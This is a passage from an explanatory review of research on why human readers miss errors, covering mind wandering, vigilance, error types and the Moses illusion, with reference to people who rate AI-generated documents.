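Fatigue is unlikely to explain a difference within 300 lines. The developers also had the last file on screen for less time than the first, which suggests that they gave it less attention. But the shorter time may not have caused the misses, because a reviewer who finds a defect may stay on that file longer to write a comment.

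Comments in real reviews follow a similar pattern. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 reviewed changes from 138 projects and found that files listed earlier received more comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. Comments are only a rough guide to detection, because a reviewer may read a file carefully and find nothing wrong.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked instead at whether files needed bug fixes after review. Among 330,343 multi-file changes, 56.7% of files in first position later appeared in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in 30th position. This small difference may not be due to order. Only large changes have a 30th file, and large changes had more later bugs anyway. Alphabetical order also tends to put certain kinds of file, such as tests, near the end. Files with more comments were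 no less likely to need later fixes, perhaps because difficult files get more comments and also have more bugs. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that position affects detection, even though it found the effect for only one defect.

### Judging pairs of texts

Raters of AI outputs often compare two texts instead of marking errors. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, gave 251 volunteers pairs of short opinion pieces. Both writers in each pair had access to an AI chatbot, but one had been warned that software would check the text for AI use. The volunteers had to say which piece a human had written, and they chose the warned writer's 54% of the time, slightly more often than chance.

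To look for fatigue, Tabach divided each judge's responses into early, middle and late thirds. There was no clear change: the judges chose the unwarned writer's piece in 45.87%, 45.74% and 46.03% of cases respectively. But the sessions were short. The judges gave 1,999 responses, about eight each, and mostly didn't expand the 150-word previews of the texts, so a typical judge saw about 2,400 words.

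The test also had little chance of detecting a change. Even if the judges had lost their slight preference, the figure would have risen by only about four percentage points. With about 670 responses in each third, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The task also had no objectively right answer, since both writers could use AI, so a steady preference doesn't show that the judges' accuracy held steady.

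The response times are more informative. The website made judges wait ten seconds before they could choose, and the fastest quarter of responses took under 10.6 seconds. These were close to chance, with 51.6% choosing the unwarned writer's piece, compared with between 43% and 45% of slower responses. Some judges may hurry from the start of a session, and comparing early and late responses wouldn't reveal that.

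### Separating fatigue, haste and a stricter criterion

Fregnan and colleagues could attribute the difference in detection to position because the same defect appeared in both places. The same approach would work for a report if its sections made sense in any order. Half the readers would check a section early and the other half late, so that missed errors wouldn't be mistaken for a decline in the readers' performance when the section's errors were just harder to find.

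Such an experiment would show that position matters, but finding out why takes more measurements. If researchers plant the errors and count false alarms, a rise in the criterion alone would suggest that readers had become more reluctant to mark errors. A lower d′ could come from fatigue or haste, and recording the time spent on each page isn't enough to separate the two. Fatigue may itself make readers speed up, and difficult pages take longer to read, so a statistical adjustment for time could mislead in either direction.

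Controlling reading time would better separate the effects of haste from those of fatigue or wandering attention. One group would read at its own pace, while another would see each page for a fixed period. If d′ falls only in the self-paced group, shorter reading times are the likely cause. If it falls equally in both, haste can't explain it, and fatigue or wandering attention becomes more plausible. The self-paced group is also needed because fixed timing removes one of the main differences between reading and a clock test, and may itself make people tire faster.

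A break before the last section isn't enough to test for fatigue. In the screening data, readers slowed down and recalled more women after a break. If readers caught more of the errors in a report after a break, it could be because they had recovered, were taking more time or had become readier to mark errors.

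## Mind wandering during long texts

Mind wandering may not show in the time a reader spends on a page, as hurrying does, because the eyes can keep moving along the lines while the reader thinks about something else. Most people have reached the bottom of a page and realised that they have no idea what was on it. A checker whose mind wanders like this will miss even obvious errors.

### Asking readers where their mind was

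Psychologists mostly measure mind wandering by asking people about it. They may tell readers to press a key whenever they notice that their thoughts have drifted, which gives a count of self-caught episodes. They may also use probes, which are interruptions at unpredictable moments to ask whether the reader was thinking about the text just then. Using both methods can reveal episodes that readers hadn't noticed, because readers who have agreed to report every lapse they notice, but are off task when probed, were presumably unaware of that lapse.

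Schooler, Reichle and Halpern used this combination in *Zoning out while reading* (2004). According to PsyBlog's *How Much Do You ‘Zone Out’ While Reading?*, their participants caught themselves drifting about 5.4 times in 45 minutes, and often didn't realise it at first.

Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010), in *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading*, followed four students as they read all of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, which took each of them 12 to 15 one-hour sessions. The students reported when they noticed themselves "zoning out", which meant that they had no idea what they had just read and had been thinking about something else altogether. Two to four minutes after each self-report or probe, a new probe asked whether they were zoning out. On average, they were doing so at 9.3% of probes. One student reported 36 episodes but was zoning out at only 4.5% of probes. Another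 reported eight, the fewest of the four, but was zoning out at 13.5% of probes. Self-reports alone would have made the second student seem more attentive than the first.

Other estimates are higher. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 20–40% of reading time from earlier work, though this is not a pooled estimate. In *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes*, people reading a clearly displayed story were off task 15.8% of the time. The estimates probably vary partly because studies define mind wandering differently. A reader who half follows a paragraph may not be zoning out by Reichle's definition, but could easily miss an error.

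Self-reports have other weaknesses. People differ in how confident they are in their answers, and they may not want to admit that they weren't concentrating. Monitoring their own thoughts may also change how they read. A probe covers only one moment, so it can't show whether the reader's mind had been elsewhere for two minutes or had kept returning to the text.

Despite these problems, answers to probes are somewhat related to how well people understand a text. Bonifacci, Viroli and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between mind wandering and reading comprehension*, pooled 73 correlations from 25 papers and found an average of −0.21. Readers who drifted more tended to understand less, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 4% of the differences in comprehension. The correlation vanished when researchers used questionnaires about people's general tendency to mind-wander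 instead of probes during reading. It also doesn't show that drifting caused the poorer understanding, because people may drift more when they find a text hard to follow.

Comprehension scores may also underestimate how much mind wandering harms checking. Reichle's four students answered 81% of their questions about the novel correctly, since a reader can miss a paragraph and still follow the plot. But a checker who misses a paragraph also misses any errors in it.

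### Eye movements during mindless reading

Readers normally look longer at long or rare words, which take more time to recognise. When the mind wanders, these differences should shrink, because the eyes move on before the word is fully processed. Reichle and colleagues reported this pattern in the seconds before students noticed that their minds had wandered or said so when prompted. Fixations, the pauses in which the eye takes in print, also became longer, in some cases a minute or more before the report.

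Neither result is well established. When probes showed that the students were off task, word length and frequency had fewer statistically significant effects on fixation times than in normal reading, but those tests had only about a tenth as much data. The estimated effect of word length on the total time spent looking at a word was larger than in normal reading in every interval from five seconds to two minutes.

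Longer fixations haven't proved a reliable sign either. Mézière and colleagues combined 16 datasets on 11 eye-movement measures, and only two measures differed reliably during mind wandering. Readers skipped more words and made fewer fixations on each word. Their average fixation was somewhat longer, but the margin of error included no difference.

However, average reading times may hide the most important change. If a reader whose mind is wandering spends less time than usual on rare words and more on common ones, the average may stay the same. In *Your mind wanders weakly, your mind wanders deeply*, Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert (2012) found signs of this in an experiment that also counted the errors readers missed.

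### Failing to notice nonsense

Thirty German students aged 17 to 20 read 50 stories from primary-school textbooks. To encourage mind wandering, the researchers advertised the experiment as "relaxed reading" and provided an easy chair with a headrest and a footstool. The stories totalled about 17,500 words and took an average of 2 hours 45 minutes to read. About once every 354 words, a sentence contained an error, and the students had to press a key when they noticed one.

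Participants missed 39% of the errors in the first half of the experiment and 44% in the second. They also wrongly flagged 7% of the error-free comparison sentences in the first half and 3% in the second. The two halves contained different kinds of errors, so the higher miss rate in the second doesn't by itself show that performance declined.

Schad and colleagues then examined eye movements on the words just before each error, where the text still made sense. In the second half, the rarity of long words had less effect on students' eye movements when they went on to miss an error. One analysis used gazes at words of ten or more letters, which came about 13 words before a nonsense word such as "begrothed". The estimated chance of mindless reading was 33% if a student looked at a rare word for at least half a second, and 60% if the look was shorter. The students' reading had already changed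 before they reached the errors, so the errors alone can't explain these misses.

In the first half, the rarity of long words affected students' gaze as usual, even before they missed an error. But before a miss, they spent less extra time on the last word of a clause or sentence, where readers tend to slow down to put its meaning together. The researchers concluded that attention can lapse to different degrees. In a weak lapse, people still recognise words but don't combine them properly, while in a deep lapse word recognition suffers too. The evidence for weak lapses is less firm, because some of the differences in time spent on final words weren't statistically significant.

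The idea does fit the pattern of errors that students noticed. In the first half, they were worse at noticing contradictions between neighbouring sentences than statements that conflicted with everyday knowledge. In the second half, they were best at spotting nonsense words and worst at spotting sentences with their nouns rearranged, such as "On all classmates, he congratulates his birthdays and the teacher".

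But lapses that differ only in length could produce a similar pattern. Noticing a nonsense word takes only a moment's attention, whereas noticing a contradiction requires attention at both sentences. Schad and colleagues reject this explanation because eye movements changed at least as early before missed nonsense words as before missed contradictions. On either account, readers of a long document can miss a contradiction if their mind wanders at either passage. If a reader is off task 20% of the time, and lapses at distant passages are independent, the reader will attend to both passages only 64% of the time.

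The miss rates measure mind wandering only indirectly. The experiment had no probes, and an attentive reader may mentally put rearranged nouns back in order without noticing. The relaxed setting may also have led to more lapses than office work would. Someone rating an AI-generated report at a desk has more reason to stay alert, but the report may be much duller than a children's story.

#### How long nonsense can continue

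In Schad's experiment, each error lasted for one sentence. In *Motivating meta-awareness of mind wandering*, Zedelius, Broadway and Schooler (2015) let each error continue until the reader noticed, or for at most five sentences. Students read an easy story one word at a time, pressing a key to move on. At 28 points in the story, nouns began to swap places, as in "The boys needed box to go to the money".

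The students noticed after an average of 1.63 sentences and completely missed about 1.5 of the 28 passages. This 5% miss rate is much lower than Schad's, probably in part because they had more chances to notice. Readers usually have only one chance to notice an ordinary factual error.

In this experiment, students given ordinary instructions who caught themselves mind wandering more often also tended to miss more of the nonsense passages, though the correlation of 0.34 fell just short of significance. Other students believed that an eye tracker, actually a dummy, could check their reports of mind wandering. Among those who were not also offered a bonus, the correlation was 0.72, which suggests that people report their lapses more accurately when they think someone can check.

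By contrast, under ordinary instructions, students who more often said they were off task when probed missed fewer nonsense passages, with a correlation of −0.58. If both measures were picking up the same lapses, these students should have missed more. Each group had only 23 to 31 students, and most missed very few passages, so a handful of people could have had a large effect on these figures, and Zedelius and colleagues urge caution about them.

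Students who were offered a bonus for accurate reports caught their minds wandering more often, but they didn't get better at detecting nonsense in the text. They couldn't go back to earlier words, whereas someone checking a document can reread the page after noticing a lapse. Noticing lapses may therefore be more useful in ordinary reading.

### Time, difficulty and interest

Mind wandering rises with time on task, and because longer texts take longer to read, this rise is hard to separate from any effect of length itself. Schad's students read for much longer than Ahr's proofreaders, who showed no clear decline over a class period. The students' sensitivity (d′) showed no clear change in the first half, but in the second it fell by an estimated 0.014 a page. Over about 108 pages, that would be a very large loss of 1.5, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true loss could be close to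 zero. The stories were in random order, so harder stories at the end are unlikely to explain the decline, but fatigue or haste could have contributed.

Making a text harder to see can increase mind wandering. In the Sherlock Holmes experiment, visual noise on the page raised the rate from 15.8% to 21.5%, and readers answered fewer questions correctly. But in *Demotivated, but still attentive*, making the text harder to read had no effect on mind wandering or comprehension. Neither experiment tested the effect of difficult ideas, which are more likely than poor print to be the problem in a technical report.

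Readers' minds tend to wander less when they are interested and motivated, but that doesn't mean raising motivation would keep them on task. In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, harder-to-read text lowered motivation without increasing mind wandering.

### Whether mind wandering causes the vigilance decrement

Resource-control theory links the vigilance decrement to growing mind wandering, but for years few researchers tested whether the two changes are connected. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) reports two studies with 730 people, in which larger increases in mind wandering went with larger declines in performance.

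*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) tested the connection in 310 students, who did a ten-minute online task. They had to press a key for every digit they saw except 3. Fifteen times during the task, they rated their attention from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task). From the first third of the task to the last, accuracy fell by about 7% and the average mind-wandering rating rose by 26%. Even then, the average was only about 1.8, so most students still said they were largely on task.

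Accuracy fell more in students whose mind wandering increased more, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two changes. The main measure of accuracy was A′, which can fall when only the response criterion changes, but d′ and the share of correct responses to the digit 3 gave consistent results.

The study measured how each student's mind wandering and accuracy changed over time, then correlated those changes across students. Students whose mind wandering increased more generally had larger drops in accuracy, but this doesn't show that a given student made more mistakes at the moments when their mind was wandering.

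The study also doesn't show that mind wandering caused the decline. Boredom or fatigue could increase mind wandering and reduce accuracy separately, and students who noticed their own mistakes may have concluded that they hadn't been concentrating. The results for motivation and interest also don't fit a simple causal explanation well. Students who reported more of either had a smaller rise in mind wandering, but their accuracy fell just as much. However, their response times stayed steadier, which fits a causal explanation better.

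Both studies used tasks in which each item stands alone, and neither involved reading. A test closer to document checking would plant errors in a text, probe readers' attention shortly after each one, and compare each reader's hit rate when on and off task. Schad and colleagues planted errors but didn't use probes. Zedelius and colleagues used both, but they compared students with one another, so they couldn't tell whether each student's misses happened while their mind was wandering.

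## Why misspellings are caught more often than wrong or missing words

Even attentive readers miss errors, and how many they miss depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) compared three kinds. The study asked 24 people aged 18 to 24 and 24 people aged 64 to 79 to proofread short passages on paper. Each passage had about 350 words and 24 planted errors, eight each in spelling, grammar and meaning. The spelling errors were nonwords such as "graeter". The grammar errors included wrong verb forms, as in "it plaster itself on the mountain", and incorrect punctuation and capitalization. The meaning errors were correctly spelled words that didn't fit the sense, such as "moon" for "sun", or swapped pairs of words, such as "smokers" and "nonsmokers".

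On average, participants found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the meaning errors. They had seven minutes for each passage, enough to finish it at 50 words a minute. Levy had allowed a minute and a half in an earlier study with similar passages. Lack of time is therefore a poor explanation for the low score on meaning errors.

Shafto's participants were also constantly reminded that the text was faulty, because it had an error about every 15 words. Ahr's students caught the smallest share of typing errors when there were few to find, so people checking a nearly finished document may well miss a larger share of errors than Shafto's participants did.

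In two further passages, each error was in bold italics, and participants only had to correct it. Their accuracy rose by 16 percentage points for spelling, 19 for grammar and 37 for meaning, to about 92%, 82% and 76%. So they could correct most meaning errors once they knew where to look. But the bold italics also confirmed that something was wrong, whereas in the other passages some participants may have noticed an odd word without being sure enough to change it. Shafto's scores count only hits, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference between error types comes from a stricter criterion for doubtful words.

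The younger adults corrected 66% of all errors and the older adults 53%. The two groups did about equally well on spelling, but the older adults did worse on grammar and meaning. They were also further behind on extracts from psychology textbooks than on easier narratives. Vocabulary can't explain the gap, because people with larger vocabularies proofread better and the older adults had larger vocabularies. Shafto suggests that readers recognise a misspelling automatically, whereas combining several words takes attention, which declines with age. Earlier research supports this distinction by showing that background noise makes it harder to find errors that depend on context but not misspellings. However, Shafto didn't measure attention, and the younger adults were probably Oxford students, some of whom may have known the textbook material.

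### How readers change their reading to look for errors

Eye movements give some idea of why misspellings are easier to find. According to Huang and Staub's (2021) *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, skilled readers fixate most of the words on a page, but they skip some, especially predictable ones, and sometimes jump back to earlier text (a regression). They also look longer at rare words and at words that are unexpected in the sentence. If the extra time on rare words grows, the reader is probably working harder to recognise words, whereas growth in the extra time on unexpected words probably means the reader is paying more attention to whether each word fits.

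In 2010, Kaakinen and Hyönä used these differences to study proofreading. Finnish speakers first read sentences for comprehension, then checked sentences for nonword errors. Even in sentences without errors, they slowed down more on rare words when checking. The extra time they spent on rare words compared with common ones rose from 81 to 141 milliseconds for long words and from 30 to 79 milliseconds for short ones. *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability* (Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues, 2014) describes and extends this experiment.

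Perhaps the Finnish readers concentrated on whether each string of letters was a familiar word, which is quicker to decide for common words. Or perhaps they read everything more carefully, in which case unexpected words should also slow them down more.

Schotter and colleagues tested these explanations in two experiments, each with 48 young adults. Participants first read 90 separate sentences for comprehension, without knowing that they would proofread later. They then checked 90 more, a third of which contained an error. In the first experiment the errors were nonwords, such as "trcak" for "track". In the second they were wrong words, such as "trial" for "trail".

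The researchers measured how long participants looked at certain words in the sentences without errors. Some of these sentences had either a common or a rare word in the same place, such as "metal" or "alloy". Others had either a predictable or an unpredictable word, such as "weeds" or "roses" for what a gardener pulled up. The table shows how many milliseconds longer participants looked at the rare or unpredictable word than at the common or predictable one, including any rereading.

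| Extra time spent on | When reading for comprehension | When proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words (nonword experiment) | 16 | 51 |
| Unpredictable words (nonword experiment) | 22 | 17 |
| Rare words (wrong-word experiment) | 8 | 63 |
| Unpredictable words (wrong-word experiment) | 21 | 75 |

When proofreaders looked for nonwords, the extra time they spent on rare words increased, but the extra time they spent on unpredictable words did not change significantly. This counts against the idea that proofreaders simply read everything more carefully. When they looked for wrong words, the extra time increased for both.

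A reader can reject "trcak" from its letters alone, but to reject "trial" they have to identify the exact word, recall its meaning and check whether it fits the sentence. Even then they may not be sure at first, because a sentence about runners who trained "on the trial" could continue with "course". This may be why the extra time on unpredictable words grew significantly only when the researchers included rereading.

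Participants' eye movements on the errors fit this explanation. On their first visit, they looked longer at nonwords than at wrong words (375 milliseconds versus 330). But they went back to 46% of the wrong words and only 28% of the nonwords, and spent longer on the wrong words in total.

Readers caught 89% of the nonwords and 81% of the wrong words, even though they read more slowly when looking for wrong words (226 words a minute, compared with 299). They also wrongly flagged slightly more of the correct sentences in the wrong-word experiment (3–4%, compared with 2%). They therefore missed more wrong words because they were less able to tell errors from correct text, not because they were more reluctant to report errors.

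Both hit rates would probably be much lower in a long document, because participants saw one sentence at a time, knew what kind of error to look for and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Someone checking a report has to look for several kinds of error at once. These results suggest that a checker whose instructions mention only typing errors will concentrate on the form of words and give no extra attention to whether the words fit.

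### Misspellings that sound right

Many real misspellings sound like the intended word, unlike "trcak" for "track". Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, tested kinds of error that people make in everyday Danish. They gave 211 students aged 17 to 20 two texts totalling about 1,500 words and containing 100 errors. The students had up to seven minutes for each text and were told to skim as fast as possible, underline any errors they noticed and avoid going back.

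The students detected 71% of word-order errors, 59% of wrong verb forms, 55% of mismatches in grammatical gender and only 33% of misspellings. They underlined an average of 12 correct words each, less than 1% of the text.

Readers therefore noticed misspellings least, whereas in Shafto's experiment they noticed them most. Much of the difference is probably because most of the Danish misspellings sounded like the correct word, as in "siste" for "sidste" ("last"), where the "d" is silent. "Labratory" in the council's notice would also sound right to some English speakers. In a French study cited by Søby and colleagues, readers noticed typing slips such as "toujousr" for "toujours" most, grammar errors less, and misspellings that sounded right least.

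The verb errors show the same pattern. Students noticed 68% of the errors when the wrong form of a Danish verb sounded different from the right one, but only 50% when the two sounded identical. Schotter and colleagues cite evidence that when the correct word is "male", English readers are less likely to notice "mail" in its place than "mile". If readers recognise words partly by their sound, an error that sounds right can still lead them to the intended word.

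Familiarity may also make some errors harder to notice. Danish students often confuse identical-sounding verb forms when they write, so they may be used to seeing these errors. Søby and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of familiarity from that of sound, because the errors that sound right are also the common ones. They also didn't test the differences between the four main types of error, which appeared in different places in the sentences and texts.

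Lack of knowledge explains some of the missed misspellings but few of the missed verb errors. In a quiz afterwards, 12% of the students' answers about spelling were wrong, compared with 1.5% of those about verb forms. Yet they had missed 41% of the verb errors while reading, which suggests that they often didn't check the verbs against rules they knew.

A spellchecker removes most nonwords, whatever they sound like. The errors left for the reader are mostly wrong, missing or repeated words, with no misspelling to reveal them.

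### Repeated, missing and transposed words

Huang and Staub describe a 2019 experiment in which adults read single sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet". Some versions left out "the" before "swing", others repeated it, and others repeated "swing". After each sentence, participants said whether anything was wrong with it. They noticed about 90% of the repeated nouns and 67% of the missing "the"s, but only 46% of the repeated "the"s. In very similar experiments, readers noticed about 86% of transpositions, such as "The boy on sat the school bus". Participants in the 2019 experiment almost never objected to a correct sentence, so they can't have caught the errors by marking sentences wrong indiscriminately.

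Readers miss some of these errors because their eyes skip the word, but skipping can't explain all the misses. Participants detected 46% of the repetitions of "the" overall and 66% when they had looked directly at both copies, so they still missed about a third of the repetitions they had looked at. If everyone had looked at both copies and detected 66%, the miss rate would have fallen from 54% to 34%, removing a little over a third of the misses. Skipping may account for even less than that, because people who look at both copies may also be reading more carefully in other ways.

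Two studies give further reason to doubt that skipping is the main cause. In a small one, 17 beginning readers aged 7 and 8 read slowly and rarely skipped the relevant words, yet they reported an error in only 18% of the sentences with a repeated "the", about as often as in sentences with no errors. In the other, whose results are preliminary, adults saw each sentence one word at a time. They couldn't skip words or see them in a different order, but they still missed about 20% of the transpositions.

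This last result also weakens another explanation of why readers miss transposed words, that they process several words at once and sometimes recognise the second before the first. Parallel processing would not easily explain why readers miss an omitted word, since there is no second word to confuse with it.

Huang and Staub favour an explanation called rational inference. In this account, readers treat what they perceive as imperfect evidence of what the text says, because writers make slips and eyes are unreliable. They combine that evidence with their expectations, as in Bayes' rule:

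P(wording | perception) ∝ P(wording) × P(perception | wording)

A wording is therefore a good interpretation if it was likely to begin with and could easily have produced what the reader perceived.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a text really repeats "the" once in every 10,000 uses, and that a reader mistakes a single "the" for two once in every 1,000. In ten million uses, there would be 1,000 real repetitions and about 10,000 false ones, so a reader who seems to see "the the" would be right about ten times out of eleven to assume that there is only one. Readers are less likely to see a longer noun twice by accident. If they did so only once in every 100,000 uses, and the noun was really repeated as often as "the", real repetitions would outnumber false ones by ten to one, and the reader should assume that the repetition is real.

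The account also explains why readers repair some errors more readily than others. When people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter", they often understand that the daughter received the candle, as if "to" came before "the daughter". They are less likely to ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". Writers leave out a small word more often than they add one, so a missing "to" is a more likely mistake than an extra one. People also make fewer of these repairs when many other sentences in the experiment are implausible. However, the test question may have suggested some of the repairs, because participants who read the first sentence then had to say whether the daughter had received something.

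Eye movements are a more serious problem for the idea that readers first perceive an error and then repair it. The repair should slow them down, but when participants failed to notice a repeated "the", their fixations and regressions were statistically indistinguishable from those on correct sentences, and the same was true of transpositions. Missing "the"s may be an exception, because readers spent longer on the following noun whether or not they noticed the error. However, that noun was also the only one that didn't always follow a short, common word, which could explain the extra time.

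Huang and Staub suggest that readers sometimes hold two words briefly before fitting either into the sentence. Readers holding both "on" and "sat" can then settle on the sensible order as part of normal reading, without a pause. This is only a proposal, and the lack of any measurable slowing fits equally well with the idea that these readers never registered the error. The evidence shows fairly clearly that readers can look at a word without noticing a problem with it, but it doesn't show at what point in reading they miss the problem.

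Slowing down may therefore help less than expected. Slower readers did notice more transpositions, with a correlation of 0.34, and there was weaker evidence that they noticed more repeated "the"s. But individual readers didn't read the sentences in which they missed errors any faster than usual. Mind wandering can add to these misses in a long document, but it is unlikely to explain most of them when people read one sentence at a time and regularly have to say whether it contained a mistake.

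### Familiar texts and one's own writing

Shafto cites earlier research in which familiarity with a text improved the detection of errors that depend on context. A familiar text is easier to understand, which could leave readers more attention for finding errors. Many writers believe that familiar text is especially hard to check, and their own writing hardest of all. That would follow if readers mentally repair errors by relying on what they expect.

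In one experiment, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, they proofread either their own essay, an unfamiliar essay by another student, or another student's essay after reading an error-free version. The errors included wrong words, such as "student like" for "student life". Compared with students checking an unfamiliar essay, those checking their own found fewer errors, while those who had previewed someone else's found more. A second experiment, with a two-week gap, suggested that extreme familiarity with one's own essay, rather than having written it, makes its errors harder to find.

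The disadvantage in proofreading one's own writing hasn't proved reliable. Of two later eye-tracking experiments, the first found no such effect. In the second, participants studied the text to make it excessively familiar, and the disadvantage was weak and not statistically significant. The experiments did confirm that people detect wrong words less often than misspellings.

In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people searched for a target letter in an essay they had written and in one by a stranger. They missed the letter less often in their own essay. This suggests that people can still look closely at the print when they read their own writing, but they can find a letter without noticing that a word is wrong.

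Overall, the evidence that some familiarity helps is stronger than the evidence that authorship harms. People who rate AI-generated documents usually haven't written them, but they may become familiar with the content by reading several versions of the same answer. The students who benefited from a preview had read a correct version first. But a rater may see the same error in both the first version and the second, and the error itself may look familiar the second time.

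## Why readers accept false statements they know enough to reject

According to the council's notice, lead is lighter than aluminium. A reader who misses this error may know nothing about lead, but readers also miss false statements when they know the relevant fact and could state it if asked. Psychologists call this knowledge neglect, and it may explain some of the meaning errors that Shafto's proofreaders left uncorrected.

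The best-known example is a trick question: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Erickson and Mattson published the first experiments on this Moses illusion in 1981. They told participants that some questions might be faulty and impossible to answer. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) summarises the first experiment and two decades of later work. In that experiment, each question appeared on a screen for five seconds, and four questions contained a wrong name like "Moses". The researchers also checked whether participants knew the right names. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants gave the ordinary answer to 52.3% of the faulty questions even though they knew enough to reject them.

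The result also holds with more than four questions. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 American participants 40 questions online, half of them faulty. Each question had four answer options, one of which was always that the question couldn't be answered in this form. Participants gave the ordinary answer to 54% of the faulty questions. The figure was 52% when the researchers counted only the questions for which participants could later recall the right name, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

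These participants rejected about 32% of the faulty questions and 2% of the sound ones. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 1.2, so participants were very reluctant to reject a question.

Readers accept some of these statements because they are hurrying. In a Dutch experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997), participants had to decide whether each question was accurately phrased. Those told to be quick and accurate accepted 33% of the faulty questions, while those told to take as long as they needed accepted 18%. However, the unhurried group also rejected more of the sound questions, so some of the improvement came from being more willing to reject questions in general.

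The form of the task also matters. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether they were true, participants accepted 26.5% of the false ones. Judging statements is closer to fact-checking than answering questions is, so this rate is probably the better guide to what a checker would miss. However, the participants judged isolated sentences and had nothing else to do.

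### Why "Moses" passes and "Nixon" does not

Experiments suggest that people don't simply notice the wrong name and answer anyway to be helpful. If they did, they should find it easier to report an error than to ignore it. In 1991, Reder and Kusbit told some participants to overlook small errors and others to reject any question that contained one. Those told to overlook errors were faster and made fewer mistakes. Speckmann and Unkelbach point out that overlooking errors may just be how people usually read, which would make it easier whatever causes the illusion. Their own multiple-choice format provides better evidence against the helpfulness explanation, because participants could see on every question that rejecting it was an acceptable answer.

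People can miss a wrong name even when they read it. Erickson and Mattson had participants read the questions aloud, and the illusion persisted. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) report in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* that readers in Reder and Kusbit's experiments spent at least as long on a wrong name when they missed the error as when they caught it.

A third possibility is that the right fact doesn't come to mind in time. Reder and Kusbit had participants study the correct facts, including that Noah took the animals, shortly before the questions. Participants then answered faster and knew more of the answers, but the illusion rate was 31% for facts they had studied and 35% for facts they hadn't. Giving checkers background reading may therefore do little to help them notice errors.

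Reder and Kusbit concluded that people retrieve the right fact but compare it with the question only roughly, a process called partial matching. Suppose a reader remembers the man with the ark by six features: male, biblical, from the Old Testament, in touch with God, connected with water, and the builder of a boat. Moses has all of these except the boat, while Nixon has only one. If four matching features are enough, the reader accepts "Moses" and rejects "Nixon". According to *The Moses illusion*, readers inspect a word carefully only if a quick check first flags a possible mismatch, which it seldom does for "Moses".

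Rough matching is usually useful. Kamas and colleagues note that people rarely meet information in exactly the form they learned it, just as a friend never looks exactly the same twice. If memory required a perfect match, people would often fail to recognise things they knew.

As the explanation predicts, readers accept more false statements when the wrong name is closer in meaning to the right one. In a Dutch study by van Oostendorp and de Mul, participants accepted 29% of false statements when the two names were closely related and 16% when they were less closely related. Similarity of sound alone seems to matter much less. When Erickson and Mattson used names that only sounded like the right one, the average illusion rate was 13.5%, and almost all of that came from one question with a rate of 53%. The other three questions had rates of 0%, 0% and 1%.

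Practice can also make a wrong name more acceptable. Before a test by van Oostendorp and Kok, participants memorised word pairs that linked the wrong names to other words from the sentences. This raised acceptance of less closely related names from 17% to 32%, and of closely related ones from 30% to 44%. The pairs made the words seem to belong together without giving participants any reason to believe the false statements. If the same happens in ordinary reading, a long report that keeps mentioning the wrong person in connection with a discovery could make it harder to notice when the report credits that person with the discovery.

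### Where to bury the survivors

To catch "Moses", readers have to recall something about the Bible. Barton and Sanford (1993) used an error that anyone who knows the word "survivors" could catch. Participants read about an air crash and had to say where the survivors should be buried. Büttner's table shows that only 60% of them noticed that survivors are alive.

Changing the word had large effects. When the question was about burying the "injured", "wounded" or "maimed", only 17.5% noticed the problem. These words also describe living people, but being alive is less central to their meaning than to that of "survivors". Adding "surviving", as in "surviving injured", raised detection to 66%. Yet only 23% noticed anything wrong when the question was about the "surviving dead", although the phrase contradicts itself. Most readers seem to have accepted the question because "dead" fits the topic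 of burial.

The setting mattered just as much. Across four versions of the question, detection averaged 37% when the accident was a plane crash and 80% when it was a bicycle crash. Plane crashes usually kill people, so a question about burial seems natural. In another experiment, detection fell from 76% to 49% when the question included details relevant to choosing a burial place.

In these experiments, readers seem to have judged how well a word suited the topic and hardly considered what the sentence said. This is a poor method of catching errors in a specialist document, where nearly every term suits the topic. A false sentence in a report on water safety will probably mention lead, pipes and legal limits, as the true ones do. The participants weren't checking a document, though. In several of the experiments, the question was one of many in a questionnaire about social issues, and nobody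 had told them to look for errors.

### Drawing attention to the error

Writers can make one part of a sentence stand out as its main point, which linguists call the focus. The focus is on Moses in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" and on the number in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark." In a French experiment by Brédart and Modolo, participants accepted far fewer false statements when the focus was on the wrong name. A later study kept the word order the same and put one word in underlined capitals. Participants accepted 14% of the false statements when that word was the wrong name and 32% when it was another word.

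Readers are also more likely to miss an error in a subordinate clause, which usually gives background information. Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to underline false information in short paragraphs, such as a claim that doctors once drew blood with rats instead of leeches. Readers caught 80% of the errors in main clauses but 69% of those in subordinate clauses. When "and" joined two clauses of equal importance, readers caught 78% of the errors in the first and 79% in the second, so an error's position in the sentence doesn't explain the difference. A reader who would question "The firm was founded in 1987" may therefore miss the same false date in "The firm, founded in 1987, makes water filters".

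Sanford and Sturt argued in a 2002 review that readers analyse the focused part of a sentence more deeply than the rest. Recordings of brain activity fit this idea. Grammatical errors usually produce an electrical response about 600 milliseconds after the incorrect word, but *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing* reports no such response to a mismatch between singular and plural when the word was outside the focus.

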